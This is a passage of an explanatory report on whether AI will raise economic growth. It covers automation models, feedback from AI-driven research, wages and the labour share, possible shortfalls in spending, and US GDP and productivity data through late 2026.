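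Next, they imagine that machines keep improving as fast as they actually did after 1950, but no new tasks are automated. The tasks machines already do become so cheap that capital's share of income falls to practically zero by 2023, compared with the actual 42 percent. Rapid improvement then affects only a tiny share of the economy, much like improvement in code in Baumol's economy after a few more decades.

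The 87 percent figure is sensitive to its assumptions. It falls to 57 percent if σ is 0.1 and rises to 134 percent if σ is 0.5, which implies that TFP would have shrunk without further automation. The language model's estimates matter more. If tasks had moved to machines at half the estimated rate, machines would have improved only 0.1 points a year faster than people, and automation would explain very little. In the January 2026 version of their paper, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the "weak link" in their results. That version attributed essentially all TFP growth since 1950 to automation, while *Past Automation and Future AI*, Balsinde's summary of their February talk, attributes around half of economic growth to it.

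They also assume that machines would have improved just as fast without moving into new kinds of work, and acknowledge that researchers would probably have worked on other things instead. But the general point holds without a precise percentage. Tractors alone could not have kept the economy growing for 70 years. AI can do so only if it keeps moving into work that it can't do today.

### Two simulated futures

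Jones and Tonetti extend their model into the future by assuming that a fixed share of output pays for research, which produces ideas that improve machines. Machines then take over more tasks in both production and research. This raises output, which pays for more research.

If machines keep improving 3.6 points a year faster than people, growth in income per person rises from 2.0 percent to about 2.5 percent by 2075. In 2060 people are 13 percent richer than they would have been with constant growth. If all machines instead improve as computers have, 9.5 points a year faster than people, growth exceeds 6 percent by 2030 and reaches 9.6 percent by 2040. In the model, income then becomes infinite before 2060 unless people always have to do some essential task. Since infinite income is impossible, this means only that growth accelerates until it reaches a limit that the model leaves out.

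The slow simulation supports the minimum version of the claim, since growth never falls below 2 percent during the next 50 years. That result depends on automation continuing to spread as it did after 1950. The fast simulation starts at 4.2 percent growth, about twice what CBO projected for the US in 2026, so it describes a break with the past that hadn't appeared by then. The figures are still changing. In Jones's slides from May 2026, growth in the fast simulation rises to 13 percent by 2040.

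In the slow simulation, having some tasks that can never be automated makes no visible difference for 75 years. Much later, growth falls towards 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at their work. If people must always do 5 percent of tasks, perfectly automating the rest multiplies output by about 3.6 when σ is 0.3, before counting the gain from workers moving into that last 5 percent. The largest one-off gain in the model could therefore keep adding to growth for generations.

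The two simulations differ so much because of the strength of the feedback. Jones and Tonetti measure it with a number called Φ (phi). When total output rises by 1 percent, and research spending with it, output per person eventually rises by Φ percent. If Φ is below one, each round of feedback is smaller than the last and growth settles at

long-run growth per person = Φ × population growth / (1 − Φ)

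Φ is 0.95 in the slow simulation. Jones and Tonetti assume that the population grows 1 percent a year, so growth would reach 19 percent, though only in the very distant future. With the 0.3 percent population growth that CBO expects for the US, the formula gives 5.7 percent. The result is also very sensitive to Φ. If Φ were 0.9, long-run growth with their population assumption would be 9 percent instead of 19. In the fast simulation Φ is about two, so each round of feedback is bigger than the one before and growth explodes.

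### AI in research

Φ would be much higher if ideas did not get harder to find. Trammell cites a 2020 study of the past century in which research effort had to grow about three times as fast as productivity. Jones and Tonetti build the same ratio into their model. If AI permanently doubled the amount of research, new ideas would at first arrive twice as fast. But as they got harder to find, the stock of ideas would end up only 26 percent larger than otherwise (the cube root of 2 is 1.26), leaving aside any feedback from higher output. Even automated research may therefore produce only a one-off gain. To raise growth permanently, AI has to keep increasing the amount of research.

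AI companies are the best place to see whether this has begun. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), in October the company's agents completed, without human help, an estimated 46 percent of the two-to-four-hour research tasks staff gave them, up from 23 percent in March. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of tasks writing the code that serves models to users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some researchers' use of agents costs as much as $23,000 a day and that OpenAI still considers people central to AI development.

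If AI did 46 percent of all research work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go 1.85 times as fast (1 / 0.54). At 79 percent it would go 4.8 times as fast, so automating the last tasks adds the most speed, as in the rest of the economy. The true speed-up is probably smaller than 1.85, because the 46 percent covers only tasks that researchers chose to hand over. Longer tasks also need more supervision. Earlier in the autumn, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed somebody to step in, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026). But with the success rate doubling in seven months, it won't stay at 46 percent for long.

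In other sciences, it is harder to tell whether AI produces more ideas or only more papers. Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026), in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, cite evidence that natural scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers as those who don't, while the range of topics has narrowed by 4.6 percent. Productive scientists may also be quicker to adopt AI, so AI may not account for all of the difference in output. But when Google DeepMind's AlphaFold2 predicted the shapes of proteins, researchers turned to proteins they had neglected.

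Competition could also push companies towards smaller ideas. In Bazzichi and colleagues' model, a successful innovator profits only until the next one comes along. AI makes ambitious ideas easier to pursue, but it also helps rivals, so innovators have less time to earn back their costs. Beyond a certain level of automation, they switch to safer, smaller improvements. Enough of these can still speed up growth.

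### The case for explosive growth

Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth even without automated research, because machines could then build more machines. Automating research alone might not have this effect.

Jones and Tonetti's own assumptions show why. They have the country investing 20 percent of its output, owning capital worth 2.5 times a year's output, and losing 5 percent of that capital to wear each year. If machines did all the work, output would grow as fast as the number of machines:

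growth = 20% / 2.5 − 5% = 3%

If each machine produced twice as much, growth would be 11 percent, and if each produced four times as much, it would be 27 percent. In today's economy, better machines can't raise growth like this for long, because each additional machine is less useful without more people to work alongside it.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) examines how advances in one field of research speed up others. Better software can help design chips, for example, and faster chips help produce better software. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth explodes if these two kinds of feedback together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* gives a simpler version of the condition, that every dollar spent on running AI must eventually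 return more than a dollar of output. In one simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and just 5 percent of the work in other sectors leads to infinite output within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if machines take over the remaining tasks fast enough.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate* gives rough odds that three kinds of feedback within AI could sustain accelerating progress: about 50 percent for better software alone, 65 percent for better chip technology and 80 percent for higher chip production. These odds are judgments, and they concern progress in AI, not GDP.

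The software loop is the quickest because it needs no new factories. Better algorithms let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers find still better algorithms. But Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that limits on how much research can happen at once might slow this loop. Trammell compares this to improving an assembly line, where more engineers help, but there is a limit to what any number of them can achieve in five minutes. The standard model that Jones and Tonetti use has no such limit, so it is too optimistic in this respect. Trammell adds that it may be too pessimistic in another, because human researchers struggle to coordinate large projects and a single larger AI might not.

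Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. He accepts most of Jones's reasoning but predicts that by about 2030 AI and robots will outperform people at every task that growth requires. σ would then no longer measure how much slow human work limits the economy, because the remaining bottlenecks wouldn't be human.

### Where the two sides disagree

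Both sides agree that growth explodes if machines can do everything. They disagree mainly about how soon that will happen and what to put in the model.

| Question | Jones and Tonetti | Those who expect faster growth |
|---|---|---|
| How fast will machines take over the remaining human tasks? | At first, about 1.7% of them a year, or 4% in the fast case | Bayesian Investor: all those that growth requires by about 2030 |
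| Can researchers target the bottlenecks? | No, one stock of ideas improves all machines | Coey: yes, and the rewards for doing so would be large |
| Does AI research have its own feedback loop? | No, it is part of research in general | Davidson and colleagues: yes, and it strengthens other research |
| Which evidence matters most? | Automation since 1950 | Coey and Bayesian Investor: AI progress in recent years |

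Several of these points come from Coey (2026), *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*. Coey also suggests treating AI agents as a third input, besides machines and people, that companies can increase by buying more computing power. In software, this already seems more accurate than Jones and Tonetti's picture, in which slow growth in the number of human workers holds back the economy.

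McCluskey fairly points out that Jones and Tonetti's data series end between 2017 and 2023, before AI agents could do much useful work, so they can't show whether automation has since sped up. But his forecast depends on robots. He thinks their software is nearly good enough and that the main obstacle is ordinary engineering problems with the hardware. Humanoid robots are still mostly in pilot projects and can't work safely beside people, so 2030 looks very early for a machine that can rewire an old building.

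*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) offers a reason why the last tasks could take longest to automate. AI learns a job from data that people create while doing it, so machines first take over work that leaves plenty of records. In the paper's model, if capital is fixed, the share of tasks that people do shrinks ever more slowly. For instance, it might halve between years 10 and 20, halve again by year 40, and again by year 80. But if capital can accumulate, the same model produces explosive growth, because data doesn't wear out and each new machine uses all of it.

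McCluskey expects bottlenecks such as energy to remain after machines replace human labour. At 30 percent growth, the economy would double every 2.6 years, which is less time than most large power stations take to plan and build.

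## Wages, profits and the spending needed to buy the extra output

The sixth premise of the growth argument is that incomes and spending keep up with output. This can fail in two ways. Most of the extra income may go to the owners of companies, chips and land, so that typical workers gain little. Or people may spend too little to buy everything the economy can produce, so that machines and workers stand idle. The first can happen without the second, because if owners spend their gains on luxury goods and data centres, GDP can grow quickly while most households are no better off.

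### One worker's budget

A worker's real income depends on the wage and on the prices of what the worker buys. Suppose a tenant takes home $50,000 a year and spends all of it. AI and robots halve the price of legal and media services and make goods 5 percent cheaper, while rent and health care rise by 10 percent.

| What the tenant buys | Yearly spending | Price change | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
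| Rent | $15,000 | +10% | +$1,500 |
| Health care | $5,000 | +10% | +$500 |
| Food, clothing, car and other goods | $20,000 | −5% | −$1,000 |
| Legal and media services | $1,500 | −50% | −$750 |
| Other services | $8,500 | 0% | $0 |
| *Total* | *$50,000* | | *+$250* |

The same purchases now cost $50,250, so on an unchanged wage the tenant is about half a percent poorer. Halving the price of legal and media services saves $750, but a 5 percent rise in rent would cancel that saving. A homeowner with the same budget, but a fixed mortgage payment instead of rent, is $1,250 better off.

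The wage usually matters more than any of these prices. A 3 percent raise would turn the tenant's small loss into a gain of about 2.5 percent. If the tenant loses the job to AI and the next one pays a fifth less, real income drops by about 20 percent. Even if legal and media services became free, the tenant would save only $1,500, compared with $10,000 in lost pay.

### How wages can rise while labour's share falls

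The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers. Multiplying it by output per hour gives the average hourly wage:

wage = labour share × output per hour

If machines take over a tenth of workers' tasks and the labour share falls from 60 to 54 percent, the effect on wages depends on how much output grows.

| | Output per hour | Labour share | Hourly wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | $100 | 60% | $60.00 |
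| Machines barely cheaper than workers | $101 | 54% | $54.54 |
| Break-even | $111.11 | 54% | $60.00 |
| Machines much cheaper than workers | $120 | 54% | $64.80 |

Economists describe two opposing effects of automation on wages. The displacement effect lowers wages because machines do work that people used to do. The productivity effect raises them because cheaper production leads to more output, and so to more demand for the work that people still do. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) includes both effects in a model of the whole economy, in which AI raises wages unless it can replace labour far more easily than most estimates suggest. Those estimates come from earlier technology, so they may be a poor guide to AI that can do whole jobs.

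The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call the second row of the table "so-so" automation, in which machines displace workers across many tasks but hardly improve productivity. With a self-service checkout, for example, the shop needs fewer cashiers, but customers scan the goods themselves and the shop saves little, so there is hardly any new spending to create other jobs. An AI tool that handles customer complaints for slightly less than a call centre would have the same effect. Workers are therefore better off if AI is far cheaper than they are than if it is just cheap enough to replace them.

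Autor and Kausik (2026) argue in *Resolving the automation paradox* that a falling labour share has usually been good for American wages. They estimate that it accounted for about 16 percent of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019, with most of the rest coming from higher productivity and more capital per worker. They also estimate that if automation lowers the labour share by 1 percent (from 60 to 59.4 percent, for example), the wage rises by 2.4 percent.

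That estimate has a serious weakness. In the simplest version of their formula, a 1 percent fall in the labour share changes the wage by

λ × ln(k) − 1 percent

where λ is the labour share and k is capital per hour worked. With a labour share of 0.6 and $200 of capital per hour, the wage rises by 2.2 percent. If k is in thousands of dollars, the same capital is 0.2 and the wage *falls* by 2.0 percent. A choice of unit shouldn't decide whether automation helps workers, so the 16 percent figure deserves little weight. The basic point, that a smaller share of a larger output can be worth more, doesn't depend on it.

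Autor and Kausik also limit their argument to competitive markets. If the labour share falls because companies gain market power and raise their prices, nothing pushes wages back up. This matters for AI because a few companies supply most of the leading models and chips.

Average wages also do not measure how much workers earn in total. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) shows that total labour income can shrink while pay in the remaining jobs holds steady or rises, because there are fewer jobs. If 100 workers earn $60,000 each and AI reduces their number to 70, each earning $70,000, the average wage rises by 17 percent, but total labour income falls from $6 million to $4.9 million.

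### Pay and the labour share in 2026

American workers now receive a smaller share of what businesses produce than at any time since records began in 1947. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put the share at 53.8 percent in the fourth quarter of 2025, which was already a record low. *U.S. businesses produced more per hour* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that it had fallen to 52.9 percent by the second quarter of 2026, on the first estimate. Output per hour has to rise by 1.7 percent to offset a drop of that size.

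The labour share probably fell again in the third quarter. Newsroom America reports that unit labour costs, or what businesses pay workers per unit of output, fell at an annual rate of 0.7 percent on the first estimate. The labour share falls whenever these costs grow more slowly than the prices businesses charge, so it fell unless prices dropped at least as fast.

Real pay has stopped growing. Real hourly compensation, which includes benefits, was 1.3 percent higher at the end of 2025 than a year earlier. In the second quarter of 2026 it was 0.1 percent lower than a year earlier, according to revised figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026). Output per hour kept rising over roughly the same time, by 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter, according to the Bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the job site's research arm, noted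 in August that workers had been producing more all year without a matching gain in real pay.

This looks like the sixth premise failing, but AI is only one possible cause. In the second quarter, hourly compensation rose at an annual rate of 2.6 percent before adjusting for inflation but fell at a rate of 3.3 percent after adjusting for it, which implies that consumer prices were rising at a rate of about 6 percent. The labour share has also been falling for decades. Autor and Kausik, using a measure that gives higher figures, put it at 67.8 percent in 1987 and 58.4 percent in 2019, before generative AI. The explanations they list include earlier technology, globalisation, weaker unions and the growing market power of large companies.

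### Young workers in exposed jobs

The clearest sign that AI may be affecting workers' incomes comes from the payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds working in the most AI-exposed two-fifths of occupations fell by about 11 percent, while the number in the other three-fifths grew by about 10 percent. These changes produce the study's headline gap of 19 percent (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81), up from 15 percent a year earlier.

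The gap comes from employers hiring fewer of these young people, not from firing more of them. Separations fell in exposed and unexposed jobs alike. The gap is largest where people mainly use AI to do a task for them, while employment is flat or rising where they mainly use it to help with a task. Base pay has hardly responded, so the loss falls on those who don't get a job, and those who do earn about what they would have earned anyway.

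Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap. In their second comparison, which covers companies with records going back to 2018, young people's employment grew 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. Allowing for the share of workers with degrees halves that difference to 9 points, and also allowing for interest rates and remote work reduces it to 8, which could be due to chance. Exposed jobs tend to need degrees, so adjusting for degrees may remove part of AI's real effect, or it may remove the effect of some other problem facing young graduates. Employment in the two groups had also diverged before ChatGPT's release, particularly during the pandemic, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in the payroll data.

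SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, says other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in the US and Britain. But it dates the start of those effects to 2022, and ChatGPT came out only near the end of that year. Brookings, a Washington think tank, says research on AI and the labour market is still at an early stage.

These losses are far too small to cause a national shortage of spending. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the workers in the study. The decline in exposed jobs took about 6 percentage points off this age group's employment, and growth in other jobs made up for most of that. Even without that growth, the loss would be about 0.6 percent of all jobs.

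### Can an economy produce more than people will buy?

Every dollar of output is also a dollar of income, so an economy always generates enough income to buy what it produces. Spending can fall short only if the people who receive the income neither spend it nor invest it. The economist Alex Imas built a simple model to see whether advanced AI could cause such a shortfall by moving income from workers to owners.

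In the model, people spend a baseline amount B whatever they earn, plus a fraction m of their income. Workers spend 90 percent of extra income and owners 20 percent, so m depends on the labour share s:

m = 0.9 × s + 0.2 × (1 − s)

Companies produce only what they can sell, so output Y equals spending, B + mY. Solving for Y gives

Y = B / (1 − m)

Before AI, the labour share is 0.60, so m is 0.62. With baseline spending B at 38, output is 38 / (1 − 0.62), or 100. AI then cuts the labour share to 0.05, which lowers m to 0.235. It also reduces prices by 30 percent, but this raises real baseline spending only to 40, because people already have most of what they want.

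If the economy kept producing 100, people would now buy only 63.5 of it (40 + 23.5). Companies would cut production, which would lower incomes and therefore spending, and so on until output reached 40 / 0.765, or about 52. Real GDP would fall by almost half despite the enormous improvement in technology.

Other labour shares can go into the same formula.

| Labour share after AI | Fraction of income spent (m) | Output if B is 40 | B needed to keep output at 100 |
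|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.62 | 105 | 38 |
| 50% | 0.55 | 89 | 45 |
| 30% | 0.41 | 68 | 59 |
| 5% | 0.235 | 52 | 76.5 |

With B at 40, output falls below 100 as soon as the labour share drops below 57 percent. If baseline spending had stayed the same, the model would have predicted a fall in output of about 17 percent when the US labour share went from 67.8 to 58.4 percent. But real GDP more than doubled between 1987 and 2019. People found new things to buy and companies invested, and the model leaves out most of this.

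Satiation accounts for much of the collapse. When prices fall by 30 percent, a baseline (B) of 40 costs what 28 did before, so people have cut their baseline spending in dollars by a quarter. If they had kept that dollar spending the same, B would be 54 and output about 71. If B more than doubled, to 80, output would not fall even with a labour share of zero.

The other crucial assumption is that saved profits are never spent. But owners can use them to buy robots or lend them to someone who builds a house. Imas therefore adds investment in a second version, where it starts at 15 percent of output. After AI, it would have to exceed 50 percent to keep output at 100. If interest rates can't fall far enough to make that much investment worthwhile, companies facing weak sales invest less, and output drops to about 37. China has invested around 40 percent of its GDP for years, so more than 50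 percent would be extreme but perhaps not absurd in an economy where machines can build more machines.

Imas thinks AI will "probably not" shrink the economy. He expects people to keep an advantage in some kinds of work, so the labour share would fall gradually and by less than in the example. Wealthy owners would find new things to buy, such as treatments that extend life, and governments would probably respond long before output halved. But he thinks weak demand could hold growth near the lower end of current forecasts, which would be low enough to matter for the minimum version of the growth claim.

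### When one company's layoffs cost another company sales

In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said that AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary and that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. Laid-off workers are also customers, so widespread layoffs can reduce companies' sales. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue that companies may still cut jobs because each keeps the whole saving from its own layoffs but bears only a small part of the lost sales.

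Suppose seven companies in an industry each pay a worker $100 per task, and AI can do the task for $30. A company that automates one task saves $70. The displaced worker finds $30 of other income, so is $70 worse off, and would have spent half of that $70 on the industry's products. The industry loses $35 in sales, split equally among the seven companies, so the company that automated loses $5 in sales and its six rivals lose $30 between them.

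Some tasks are harder to automate than others, so say that the extra cost per task of fitting AI into the business starts at zero and rises by $1 with each additional percent of tasks automated. A company that counts only its own lost sales gains $65 per task before this cost, so it automates 65 percent of tasks. If the seven companies could decide together, they would count the full $35 of lost sales and stop at 35 percent. Averaged over all tasks, profit would then be $6.13 higher than without AI. When each company decides alone, profit is only $1.63 higher, so the owners earn less than they could have, and workers lose income.

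No company can avoid the problem by automating less, because it would still suffer from its rivals' layoffs. A universal basic income would support spending but wouldn't change a company's decision about whether to automate each task. Neither would a proportional tax on profits, since the choice that maximises profit before the tax also maximises it afterwards. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas favour a tax on each automated task, $30 in this example, which makes each company pay for the sales its rivals lose when it automates. Retraining also helps. If displaced workers found jobs that paid as well as their old ones, the problem would disappear, and if the new jobs paid better, companies would automate too little.

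The model gives less cause for concern about economic growth than the paper's title suggests. Every company produces the same amount whether people or machines do the work, and when spending falls, the price falls until everything sells, so profits and wages fall but real output does not. The basic version also assumes that owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products. In the example, sales would not fall if owners spent half of each dollar saved by automation on those products. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas respond that layoffs across many industries would reinforce one another. This is plausible, but owners would also spread their spending across many industries.

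They suggest looking for falling profits alongside mass layoffs, since cost-saving technology normally raises profits. They acknowledge that displacement is not yet large enough. The labour share is at a record low, so the share of business output going to profits and other payments to capital is at a record high, and there is no sign of the trap in the national figures.

### Too little saving instead of too much

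Output can also shrink because people save too little. Imas describes *Robots Are Us*, a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues in which young workers save part of their wages, and these savings pay for the economy's machines and buildings. Some workers write computer code, and others provide personal services that no machine can replace.

When code begins to last longer, coders are at first in great demand and the economy booms. But as old code accumulates, it reduces the need for new code, much as there is little reason to pay anyone to improve a chess program that already beats every human. Coders move into personal services, and wages fall in both coding and services. Young people then have less to save, so the next generation has fewer machines.

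In one simulation, where people are inclined to save little, national income first rises by 7.8 percent and then falls to 4.2 percent below its starting point. Wages end up 25 percent lower and the physical capital stock 65 percent lower. If people are much more inclined to save, the same technology makes them permanently better off. Each period in the model lasts 30 to 40 years, so governments and households would have plenty of time to react.

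In Imas's model owners save too much, and in Benzell's workers save too little, so the two models can't both describe the same economy at the same time. Edhan and Hellman work out when automation no longer needs workers' savings, a point they call "breakaway". Suppose further automation requires $20 billion of investment a year and owners save 40 percent of their income. If owners earn $40 billion, they supply $16 billion and workers have to supply the rest. Once owners earn $50 billion, they can pay for all of it. Wealthy Americans save a much larger share of their income than other people do, so a shortage of savings seems the less likely problem for the US.

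### The Citrini scenario and the replies

In February 2026, *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), an essay by the investment research firm Citrini Research, spread fear of a collapse in spending to stock market investors. It is written as a memo from June 2028, when US unemployment has reached 10.2 percent and share prices have fallen 38 percent from their peak. Citrini Research calls it "a scenario, not a prediction".

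In the scenario, companies lay off office workers and spend part of the savings on better AI, which allows more layoffs. The laid-off workers spend less, and companies that lose sales buy still more AI to cut costs. One company cuts its spending on staff from $100 million to $70 million and raises its spending on AI from $5 million to $20 million. A product manager who earned $180,000 ends up driving for Uber for $45,000, and people like her push down pay for existing drivers. Because office workers account for about three quarters of discretionary consumer spending and hold many of the country's mortgages, their lost income also hurts shops and banks.

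The essay calls the result "Ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the real economy. This can't last long, because GDP counts what somebody buys plus any unsold stock, and companies don't keep making things that pile up in warehouses. The company in the example has also cut its total costs by $15 million. That money goes to its customers as lower prices or to its owners as profit, and the scenario can happen only if most of it goes unspent.

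Neil Shearing, chief economist of the consultancy Capital Economics, makes this objection in *On that AI "doom loop"* (2026), a reply to Citrini. If AI replaces travel agents and insurance brokers, those firms lose revenue, but their customers pay less and have more to spend on other things. Shearing accepts that demand could fall and unemployment rise if a few technology companies collected most of the gains as excess profits and saved them. Governments could then tax those profits and spend the money, and the pandemic showed that they can act on a large scale. He expects the overall economic effect of AI to be positive.

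Fortune (2026) reported that the trading firm Citadel Securities also published a rebuttal, by Frank Flight, which drew on current economic data. Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, compared the episode to the panic over Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion. Current data can't refute a scenario set in 2028, but they can test its early stages. The essay has layoffs starting in early 2026, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no widespread job losses by June. Shearing's argument is stronger because it applies at any date. It leaves open whether customers or owners get most of the savings, which depends on competition between AI companies and between the businesses that use them.

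### How interest rates, investment and transfers could fill the gap

Normally, extra saving lowers interest rates, and lower rates encourage investment. Suppose a $1 million robot line would earn $40,000 a year. At an interest rate of 5 percent, borrowing the money costs $50,000 a year, so the line isn't worth building. At 3 percent it costs $30,000, so the company borrows the savings and spends them on the line. A central bank can speed this up by cutting its own rate.

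Cutting interest rates stops encouraging investment when a company doesn't expect to sell what a new production line would make, because a machine that earns nothing isn't worth building even if the company can borrow at zero interest. Rates also can't go much below zero, since savers would withdraw their money as cash. In Imas's second model, both problems occur together.

In *Transformative AI*, a speech at the Bank of England, Korinek (2026) says that AI affects interest rates in two opposite ways. Building data centres and power stations takes a lot of money, which raises the natural interest rate, the rate at which spending matches what the economy can produce. Workers who fear for their jobs save more, which lowers it. So far the building boom seems to have had the larger effect. Consumer prices rose at an annual rate of about 6 percent in the second quarter of 2026, so US spending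 did not look too low. A shortage of spending would be a greater danger if the boom ended just as layoffs spread, because lower investment and higher saving would then both reduce demand.

Korinek considers interest rates a blunt tool when income losses are concentrated among certain workers. A rate cut encourages everyone to borrow, including people in industries that are already short of staff, and does little for an unemployed paralegal. Taxes and public spending can direct money to people who have lost income and would spend it.

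In Imas's extreme case, the labour share is 5 percent, so owners receive 95 of every 100 in income. To keep output at 100, the government would have to transfer about 52 of that to workers, a 55 percent tax on owners' income. If it transferred only 20, output would settle at 64. At a labour share of 50 percent, a transfer of about 7 would be enough to keep output at 100. The problem is manageable if the labour share falls slowly and governments raise transfers to match, but very hard if the share collapses within a few years.

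Owners might resist such taxes or move their profits abroad. Imas prefers a public fund that owns part of the country's capital and pays every citizen a dividend, as Alaska's does with its oil money. People couldn't sell their stakes, so even those without a wage would still get a share of the profits. In the extreme case, the fund would need to own about 55 percent of all capital, so it would have to start buying long before the labour share collapsed.

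A tax on automation, which Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recommend, would support spending by slowing layoffs, but it would also slow the productivity gains that the growth argument depends on. If savings were too low, as in Benzell's model, giving more money to people who spend nearly all of it would make the shortage of machines worse. A fund that reinvested part of its returns would help whether the problem was too little spending or too little saving.

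## What US data show by late 2026

AI adds to GDP growth in two ways. Companies add to output while they build data centres and power stations for AI. Companies that use AI add to output if their workers produce more per hour. If the growth argument is right, the second effect should appear. The first would happen even if AI turned out to be useless.

In a July Federal Reserve staff note, *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) look for both effects in public data. They conclude that the US is still mostly in the buildout phase. Investment is booming and more businesses use AI each month, but national productivity figures don't yet show a clear effect.

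### How much growth comes from building AI?

GDP is the sum of consumption, investment, government spending and exports, minus imports. Statisticians subtract imports because GDP counts only what a country produces, while the spending figures include imported goods. Suppose a company builds a data centre for $100 million, of which $60 million pays for chips and servers from Taiwan and $40 million for American construction work. Investment rises by $100 million and imports by $60 million, so GDP rises by $40 million. Looking at investment alone would overstate the effect on GDP by a factor of 2.5.

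Growth also depends on how much investment changes from one year to the next, not on its level. In the next table, an economy produces $1,000 billion a year of goods and services other than AI investment, and foreign suppliers again provide 60 percent of the value of its AI investment.

| Year | AI investment | Imported part | Part that counts in GDP | Effect on GDP growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
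| 1 | $10bn | $6bn | $4bn | – |
| 2 | $20bn | $12bn | $8bn | +0.4 points |
| 3 | $30bn | $18bn | $12bn | +0.4 points |
| 4 | $30bn | $18bn | $12bn | 0 |
| 5 | $20bn | $12bn | $8bn | −0.4 points |

In the fourth year, companies spend as much as ever, but AI investment no longer adds to growth. In the fifth, they still spend twice as much as at the start, but AI investment reduces growth.

Estimates of AI's share of recent US growth differ mainly because they treat imports differently. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated in September 2025 that information processing equipment and software had accounted for 92 percent of GDP growth in the first half of that year. His figure counted equipment at its full price, even if it was imported. Furman added that without the AI boom, interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower, and that growth in other sectors might have made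 up about half of the difference.

According to *AI Spending Powers 65% of GDP Growth*, from the investment firm Apollo Global Management, AI investment added about 1.3 percentage points to real GDP growth over three quarters, when the economy grew by roughly 2 percent. Software and computers contributed most. If the 1.3 points include imported computers at full price, the 65 percent share is much too high, because GDP excludes imports. For example, if computers account for 0.7 of the 1.3 points and 80 percent of them are imported, subtracting those imports leaves about 0.74 points and lowers AI's share of growth to 37 percent. Companies would also have bought some of the software without AI, since they were buying accounting programs long before ChatGPT.

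Goldman Sachs's estimate is far lower. Its economists, led by Jan Hatzius, estimate that American companies spend about $600 billion a year on AI, but that this has raised real GDP growth by only about 0.1 percentage points, according to a Taiwanese news report by 方 (2026), *高盛估AI支出僅拉抬美GDP約0.1百分點 成長效益恐在2027年趨緩*. The report says the effect is small because most of the money goes to foreign makers of chips and servers.

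The bank expects a larger boost in 2027. Reuters' *AI to stay dominant force behind US business investment in 2027* (2026) gives two Goldman forecasts, 0.6 points if investment in semiconductors is included and 0.2 points if it isn't. Goldman says official statistics undercount that investment. This could make growth look weaker than it is. If statisticians count a shipment of chips as an import but not as investment, measured GDP falls by the full price of the chips, even though American companies have produced no less.

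| Estimate | Period | Boost to GDP growth |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Three quarters | 1.3 points in total |
| Goldman Sachs | Late 2026 | About 0.1 points |
| Goldman Sachs, without semiconductors | 2027 | 0.2 points |
| Goldman Sachs, with semiconductors | 2027 | 0.6 points |

The national accounts have no line for AI, so Soto and colleagues estimate its contribution to growth by adding up the contributions of software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then adjusting for trade in computers and parts. Any such estimate is inexact, partly because trade figures don't show which imported computers went into data centres and which went to households. They therefore subtract only a fraction of the imports, equal to capital goods' share of all capital and consumer goods imports. If a country imports $90 billion of capital goods and $60 billion of consumer goods, the fraction is 60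 percent. In a data centre boom the true fraction is probably higher, because households don't buy servers, so the method may subtract too little.

By this measure, AI investment contributed meaningfully to growth from the start of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026. The contribution varied widely because in some quarters a jump in imports offset much of the jump in investment.

### Output per hour

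Output per hour in nonfarm businesses rose 2.4 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, revised up from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' (BLS) first estimate of 2.1 percent, according to Reuters' *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (2026). That is well above the average of 1.6 percent since 2007, and above the roughly 2 percent that would bring growth per person in the 2030s back to its historical rate. If productivity kept growing this fast, the minimum version of the growth claim would come true, whatever the cause.

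Productivity grew even faster in the third quarter alone. BLS first estimated the annualised rate at 3.6 percent, then raised it to 4.9 percent in December. An annualised rate is how much productivity would grow in a year if it kept the same pace for four quarters. The actual rise over the three months was about 1.2 percent.

Annualising also magnifies errors. The upward revision followed an upgrade to GDP growth in the same quarter, from an annual rate of 3.4 percent to 4.3 percent. That means the economy produced about 0.2 percent more in those three months than statisticians had thought. Revisions of this size are common in both directions.

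| Quarter | First estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.8% | 1.8% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 3.6% | 4.9% |

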